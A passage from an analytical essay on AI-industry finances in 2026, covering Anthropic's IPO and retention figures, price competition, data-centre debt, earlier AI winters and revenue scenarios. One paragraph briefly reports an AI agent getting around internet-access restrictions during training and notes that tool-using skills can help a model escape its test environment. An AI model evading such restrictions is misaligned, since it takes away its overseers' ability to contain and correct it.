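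The result is an average, so it can hide large differences between customers. Suppose ten customers each paid $10,000 a year ago. If one now pays $810,000 and the other nine still pay $10,000 each, the total has risen from $100,000 to $900,000, and retention is 900%. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* recommends looking at the median for this reason. Anthropic's revenue is fairly concentrated, as about a quarter comes from its five largest customers, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

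Anthropic's definition probably raises the figure too. According to Protos' *Anthropic outranks most IPOs in history*, the definition includes any customer that paid at least $1 in the same quarter of the previous year, even a company that had just begun a small trial. It leaves out Pro and Max subscribers, whose monthly fees can't grow ninefold without a change of plan. The data company Snowflake reported about 150% when it went public, which was already unusually high.

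Even with these reservations, 900% is good evidence that many customers found the tools worth using more after trying them, because such a large increase is hard to explain by curiosity alone. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was about $1.4 billion. If all of it came from customers that the measure counts, those customers paid about $12 billion in the same quarter a year later, out of total revenue of about $17 billion.

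But retention measures how much customers spend, not how much they benefit. A customer's bill rises whether an agent completes nine times as many useful tasks or uses nine times as many tokens on the same tasks. Muppidi and Hirsch also note in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that many customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time.

To keep computing costs at their present share of revenue, Anthropic has to grow its revenue about 2.4-fold over the year. With no new customers, that would take retention of about 240%, which is far below the current 900% but well above Snowflake's. With many new customers, it would take less.

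### Competition on price

Customers can gain a great deal from AI programming while the companies that sell it earn little. If two models do a job equally well, a customer has no reason to pay more for one of them, however valuable the job is. The price then tends towards the cost of running the model, which leaves nothing to pay for training the next one. Open models increase this pressure because any cloud company can download one and sell access to it without having paid for its training.

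The automatic checks that make programming good for training models also make it easier for customers to switch, which makes high prices hard to protect. Suppose a leading model charges $20 for a programming task, and an open model charges $5 but succeeds only three quarters of the time. With reliable tests, a company can try the open model first and send only the failures to the leading one. Its average cost per task falls from $20 to $10, and the leading company's revenue per task falls from $20 to $5. Without tests, someone would have to check every answer from the open model, which could easily cost more than the $10 saved.

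Falling prices haven't reduced total spending so far. Michael Chui of McKinsey says the cost per token has declined, but companies' token use has grown even faster. If the price halves and use triples, the bill rises by half. But if companies capped their budgets, lower prices would get them more tokens without bringing the seller more money.

Anthropic's main protection is that customers want its newest models. Versions released in the six months to September 2026 brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue. If open models were six months behind, they would mostly be competing with products that account for less than a fifth of its sales. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, also thinks new models drive growth. Mowshowitz attributes the slower third quarter partly to customers disliking several Claude models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them, so even a short period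 without the preferred model may cost Anthropic sales.

The company therefore has to keep training new models just to keep its present revenue. Accountants treat most of that training as research, not as a cost of serving customers, which makes each sale look more profitable than it is. OnlyCFO calculates that if half of Anthropic's research and development counted as a cost of sales, its gross margin for the first half of 2026 would have been about 55.5%, compared with about 85% if only the cost of running Claude for paying customers counted. The choice of half is arbitrary, but some adjustment is reasonable for a product that customers replace within months.

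Some customers may be paying for Claude so they can build competing models. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including AI companies that trained their own models on Claude's answers. That would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over the first nine months. Anthropic would lose revenue now if it blocked these customers, but serving them could help cheaper rivals catch up sooner.

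## Could investment still collapse into an AI winter?

AI funding has collapsed twice, in the 1970s and from the late 1980s. The second is the more worrying precedent for today's companies because the industry had paying customers at the time.

### The two earlier winters

The first AI winter began when governments cut funding. In 1966, a committee known as ALPAC told American government agencies that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much. The agencies then withdrew most of their support. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI methods worked on small demonstration problems but failed on realistic ones, partly because the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten choices at each step, a five-step problem has 100,000 possible solutions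 and a twenty-step problem has 100 billion billion. Britain then stopped funding AI research at all but a few universities. Because a few public agencies had paid for most AI research, the field could lose most of its money after one or two critical reports.

The second winter followed a commercial boom. In the 1980s, companies sold expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of if-then rules collected from specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation used one to check that computer orders included all the right parts, and estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. But somebody had to write new rules whenever the products changed, and the programs failed on cases that no rule covered. Many expert systems ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for the main programming language of AI research. Sales of these machines collapsed from 1987 because ordinary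 workstations could do the same work for less.

Today's AI market is much larger than that of the late 1980s, when the whole industry had sales of a few billion dollars a year. Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses spent $34 billion on AI programming alone in 2026. A language model can also read the documentation for a new product, whereas an expert system needed new rules. But AI companies again depend on specialised hardware that could lose its value quickly, and investors may again be treating success on well-defined tasks as a sign that AI will soon handle messier work.

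### Three kinds of downturn

Revenue from programming offers different degrees of protection against a fall in share prices, a slowdown in scaling and a true AI winter.

Automatically checkable work does little to support share prices, which already reflect expectations of enormous growth. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) put Anthropic's value in November at about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months. If sales tripled but investors then paid only 10 times sales, the company would be worth a quarter less.

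In a scaling slowdown, companies keep spending heavily but their budgets stop multiplying. Programming revenue can prevent that only if it multiplies too.

Revenue from programming is the best protection against a true winter, because a company with enough sales can keep training models after investors lose interest. Anthropic's customers already paid for nearly all of its research in the first half of 2026.

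A fall in an AI company's value can still lead to a fall in investment, because the company has to sell a larger share of itself to raise the same amount. A company worth $1 trillion can raise $50 billion by selling about 5% of itself, but if its value falls to $250 billion, it has to sell about 20%.

### A record share sale in a falling market

Anthropic began trading on 19 November 2026 after raising $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in a first share sale, according to Gulf News' *AI giant Anthropic achieves historic $1.75 trillion valuation on first trading day*. The banks that ran the sale then bought more shares, bringing the total to $93.5 billion. Investors had asked for seven times as many shares as were available, according to Mascarenhas, Reinicke and Cha in *Anthropic pares IPO gains as shares slide 5% in after-hours trading*.

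The price then swung widely. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gives the low shown below, and UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut* gives the December close.

| Date | Share price |
|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 |
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 |
| 25 November, lowest point | $73.85 |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 |

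Anthropic's business can't have changed that much in two weeks. Part of the movement probably came from the supply of shares. Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day* reports that employees and early investors could sell up to 315 million shares from the first day, and up to 303 million more from 15 December. Funds that track share indexes also have to buy the stock, whatever their managers think of it. For the funding loop, the share price matters less than the $93.5 billion, which Anthropic keeps even if its shares fall.

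Other technology shares had been falling for weeks. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology companies, was set to lose more than $2 trillion in value in October. By 20 November, the broader S&P 500 had fallen at least 10% from its peak. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had its worst week since 2008, according to *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026).

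Investors sold partly because they worried that AI spending would take too long to pay off, but also because interest rates were rising and Nvidia's chief executive had resigned. Nvidia's shares rose nearly 30% in a day when the company reinstated him, so a large part of their earlier fall had little to do with demand for AI.

The falls had barely affected spending by the end of October. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted more than $210 billion of capital expenditure by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies still planned to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year.

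### From cash to debt

For years, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle paid for data centres with cash from their older businesses, but that cash no longer covers the cost. In the first nine months of 2026, they generated a record $542.9 billion from their operations, while their capital expenditure was $556.9 billion, according to *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026). Capital expenditure had not exceeded operating cash in any earlier year of the data, which begin in 2011. A year before, the five companies had $143.5 billion left over.

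Companies often spend spare cash on buying back their own shares, and the five companies have already cut this spending from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion, so further increases in investment will mostly have to come from higher earnings, borrowing or selling shares. Amazon alone took on $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter.

*五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) reports that the rating agency S&P expects six large companies, these five and SpaceX, to keep spending more cash than they generate in 2027 and not to recover until 2029. Goldman Sachs counted $687 billion of new AI-related debt by 3 November, according to Inc. Russia (2026). The largest cloud companies had also promised to pay $1.9 trillion for equipment and services, $685 billion of it by the end of 2027. They would owe that money even if customers stopped increasing their spending on AI.

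Goldman thinks the supply of credit is becoming the main limit on further borrowing. Investment funds cap how much they lend to one company or industry, so even a healthy borrower can face higher rates if the funds already hold a lot of AI debt. Bank of America expects AI borrowing to reach $685 billion in 2027 and then fall 23% in 2028, as reported in UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*. The two banks must define AI debt differently, because Bank of America's forecast implies only about $523 billion for 2026.

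Lenders still distinguish sharply between borrowers. Microsoft received orders of about $115 billion for a $25 billion bond in October, according to Globes' *הנתון שמסביר מה מבהיל כל כך את וול סטריט* (2026). The next day, S&P changed its outlook for Meta's credit rating to negative because it was unsure when Meta's AI investments would earn more than they cost. Meta disputed this. It also announced plans to raise up to $97.5 billion by selling shares, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD said they would buy some of them. These suppliers would be helping to finance their own customer, so if Meta's investments failed, they would lose money on the shares as well as sales.

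CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to other companies, shows how quickly credit can become expensive. It has about $50 billion of debt, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Private credit roundup*. In mid-October, some of its bonds yielded 15% to 16% a year. Insuring $1 million of its debt against default cost about $120,000 a year.

The yield is the return to an investor who buys the bond at its current price, so it rises when the price falls. A higher yield doesn't change the interest CoreWeave pays on its existing bonds, but it roughly indicates what similar new borrowing would cost. In June, Applied Digital had borrowed at 7% to build a data centre for CoreWeave, down from 10% the previous November (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). Those bonds financed a particular building, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But on $10 billion of debt,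 the difference between 7% and 16% is $900 million a year in interest.

High yields can have causes other than weak demand. An investor interviewed in Mint's *The riskiest corner of the AI trade is crashing into higher rates* was more worried that CoreWeave needed to borrow too much, and the research firm CreditSights expected the company to use up about $80 billion of cash over three and a half years. Interest rates in general had also reached two-decade highs.

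CoreWeave can still borrow far more cheaply against a strong customer's contract. In December it raised $4.35 billion at 3 percentage points above the benchmark rate, according to 聯合新聞網's *需求強！CoreWeave籌43.5億美元、認購金額破百億 成功壓低借款成本*. CoreWeave secured the loan with the chips that will serve its contract with Meta, so lenders were relying largely on Meta to pay. Loans like this keep construction going, but they also expose lenders to losses if a large customer stops paying.

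### The railway crash of 1873

On his blog, Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith compares this borrowing with the American railway boom. In September 1873, the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed after it couldn't sell enough Northern Pacific Railway bonds. Many railways went bankrupt in the panic that followed. Trains were useful and the country went on to build far more track, which shows that a technology can succeed too late to save the people who borrowed to build it.

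Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 10% to build a data centre that will eventually earn $2 billion a year. The interest is $1 billion a year. If the data centre earns only $600 million in each of its first two years, the company can't pay and the lenders take over. They might sell the data centre for $4 billion. At that price the new owner earns 15% a year from the start, and 50% once earnings reach $2 billion. Customers keep their service, but the first owner has lost the data centre and the lenders have lost $6 billion of the $10 billion they lent.

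When Smith first considered the comparison in 2025, he thought the danger wasn't imminent because the large companies were mostly spending their own cash. Since then, AI revenue has grown even faster than spending, thanks largely to programming agents, so he doesn't see an obvious crash coming soon. But the companies now borrow much more, so he thinks any slowdown in revenue growth could do far more damage.

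The comparison with railways is weaker in one respect, because track lasts for decades and AI chips become outdated within years. A bankrupt data centre's buildings and power connections would keep much of their value, but its chips would need replacing, so the next owner would inherit less than the buyers of bankrupt railways did.

### Hanson's test

The economist Robin Hanson proposes a test of whether AI investment is justified. In Overcoming Bias' *When AI Day of Reckoning?*, he estimates that the world spends $1 trillion to $2 trillion a year on software, and that most firms have many projects they would start if software were cheaper. He expects software spending to more than double if the total cost of software falls by half. Spending should therefore grow visibly within about three years of a widespread consensus that AI makes software much cheaper. If it doesn't, he would conclude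 that AI cuts costs much less than its supporters hope, and would expect a crash.

His prediction depends heavily on how strongly demand responds to price. If demand has a constant elasticity ε, halving the price multiplies total spending by 2^(ε − 1). Spending stays the same if ε is 1, rises by 41% if it is 1.5, and doubles if it is 2. Weak growth could therefore mean customers didn't want much more software even though AI had made it cheaper.

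The cost of software also includes much more than writing code, as Hanson notes. If writing code is 30% of the cost and becomes ten times cheaper, the total cost falls by only 27%. If ε is 2, spending would then rise by about 37%, which could be hard to distinguish from the industry's ordinary growth if it happened over several years. The figures might also leave out software that companies now build for themselves with AI instead of buying.

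In an April update, Hanson gave roughly even odds that AI will help software spending grow two- or threefold over the next decade. In that case, he expects 10% to 20% of that spending, or $400 billion to $600 billion a year, to go to AI, and AI revenue from all other industries combined to be about as large. Total AI revenue would then be around $1 trillion a year.

If software accounted for $400 billion of that, its share would be at least 12 times Menlo's estimate for programming in 2026. The total would also exceed the roughly $725 billion a year of depreciation that the four largest companies would eventually face if they held capital expenditure at its 2026 level. But it would leave limited money for electricity, staff and interest, and would not support growing budgets. If the consensus on AI programming formed in 2025, Hanson's evidence would arrive around 2028, after the cloud companies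 have to pay the $685 billion.

### Why budgets can't keep multiplying

Even if the AI industry succeeds, its spending cannot grow faster than the economy indefinitely. The four largest companies' planned capital expenditure rose 77% in 2026. At that rate, it would reach about $1.3 trillion in 2027, $2.3 trillion in 2028 and $7.1 trillion in 2030, the last of which is more than a fifth of current US output. Nesov's projection that a single training system would cost $770 billion by 2030 leads to a similar conclusion.

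Companies have increased their spending this fast partly by drawing on new sources of money. They used spare cash first, then cut share buybacks, and now they borrow and sell shares. Each source can pay for a jump in spending, but once a company has stopped buying back shares, it can't free up more money that way. By around 2030, the money for further growth in spending will probably have to come mainly from AI revenue. If AI made the whole economy grow much faster, spending could rise further, but investors would have to pay for the data centres before they knew whether that faster growth had happened.

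Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing" earlier, from 2027. This fits his argument that companies could increase reinforcement learning quickly only while it was a small part of the cost of training.

If spending growth slowed, AI would still progress, because chips would keep improving and researchers would keep finding more efficient methods. But computing power would grow far more slowly than it does now, so improvements that depend on larger systems would take much longer.

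### What money can't buy quickly

Supply delays and building restrictions can limit AI investment even when funding is available. Microsoft spent about $5 billion less than planned in the third quarter because other companies delivered data-centre capacity late, and it reduced its plan for the year by the same amount. A large data centre needs a grid connection and heavy electrical equipment, both of which can take years to obtain, as well as permission to build. Goldman Sachs estimated in November that temporary bans on new data centres could affect 45% of the capacity planned in the United States.

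Memory is another constraint. AI chips need fast memory nearby to hold the model's numbers, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of it. SK Hynix raised $26.5 billion from a share sale in July, but a new memory factory takes years to build and bring up to full production.

These delays can help or hurt the funding loop. A company with an unfinished data centre may owe interest before it has anything to sell. On $10 billion borrowed at 10%, a six-month delay costs $500 million in interest. But shortages make it harder for the industry to build far more than customers want, as it might if every approved project went ahead on time.

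Safety pauses became another limit in 2026. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August on models it planned to deploy, and held its largest planned run for longer, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

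The pauses mainly affected reinforcement learning with tools, the kind of training the data loop depends on. In this training, a model attempts tasks by running programs, and the same skill can help it escape its test environment. Losing two weeks of training has little effect on a year's progress, but cancelling a release does more harm because customers mostly pay for the newest models and the company still has to pay for its computers. New laws could make pauses longer or more frequent, and Mascarenhas and colleagues expect the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections to change the rules for the industry.

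### Three ways the next few years could go

Suppose an AI company starts with revenue of $100 billion a year, half of it from programming. It has signed contracts for $70 billion of computing in the first year, $120 billion in the second and $180 billion in the third. Its other costs equal 35% of revenue. These figures are invented, but real computing contracts also grow quickly.

| What happens | Revenue in years 1, 2 and 3 | Shortfall over three years |
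|---|---|---|
| Revenue keeps growing by 70% a year | $100, $170 and $289 billion | $7 billion |
| Revenue levels off | $100, $110 and $110 billion | $162 billion |
| Programming levels off at $75 billion and other work grows by 20% a year | $100, $135 and $147 billion | $122 billion |

If revenue keeps growing, the company makes a surplus in the third year, and investors would probably cover the small shortfall before then. Its share price could still fall if investors had expected more, and shortages of power or memory could slow its growth. But the company could keep training larger models until its budget reached the limits that apply around 2030. Anthropic's recent results are closest to this case.

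If revenue levels off, the company would need to raise $162 billion from investors just after its growth had stopped. It would cut training first, because it has already promised to pay for the computers. It might then have to renegotiate its contracts or default on them, which would leave its suppliers with loans to repay and no customer. The largest cloud companies could rely on their older businesses, but companies like CoreWeave might not survive.

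OpenAI is the company to watch for signs of a collapse in investment. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) carries a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. OpenAI has agreed to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, an average of more than $180 billion a year. It is now seeking $20 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from an initial goal of at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*.

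Two flat months don't show that revenue has levelled off, though. OpenAI hasn't publicly attributed them to a lasting loss of demand, and the Journal's sources mostly blame a disappointing model, GPT-6.2. Anthropic's sales were still growing in October, so some customers may have switched suppliers instead of spending less. OpenAI also had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, which gives it time to recover.

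A wave of defaults would resemble the Panic of 1873 more than the AI winter of the late 1980s, provided customers kept using the tools. Bankrupt owners would sell computing power cheaply, so the surviving companies could train models for less. Investment would fall sharply but could recover within a few years. If customers also cut back, the survivors would have too little revenue to rebuild, and the downturn would become a true winter.

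The third possibility is that customers will have as much AI programming as they want before models become good enough at other work to replace the lost growth. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes a milder version, in which people gradually find additional well-defined tasks to hand to AI. Revenue from other work would then keep rising, but too slowly to support budgets that multiply every year.

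The harm from saturation depends on how much computing the company has already agreed to buy. If it had foreseen the saturation and committed to only $90 billion of computing in each of the second and third years, its three-year shortfall would be less than $2 billion, and it would have a sound business with smaller ambitions. With the larger contracts, it needs $122 billion, and investors who had paid for the prospect of general ability would have good reason to refuse.

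Programming revenue might also fall after it levels off. Once new models stop being noticeably better at the programming customers need, open models can catch up and force prices down. If the company in the example had to halve its programming prices in the third year and its sales volume didn't grow, its total revenue would drop from $147 billion to about $110 billion, which is what it would earn if all its revenue had levelled off.
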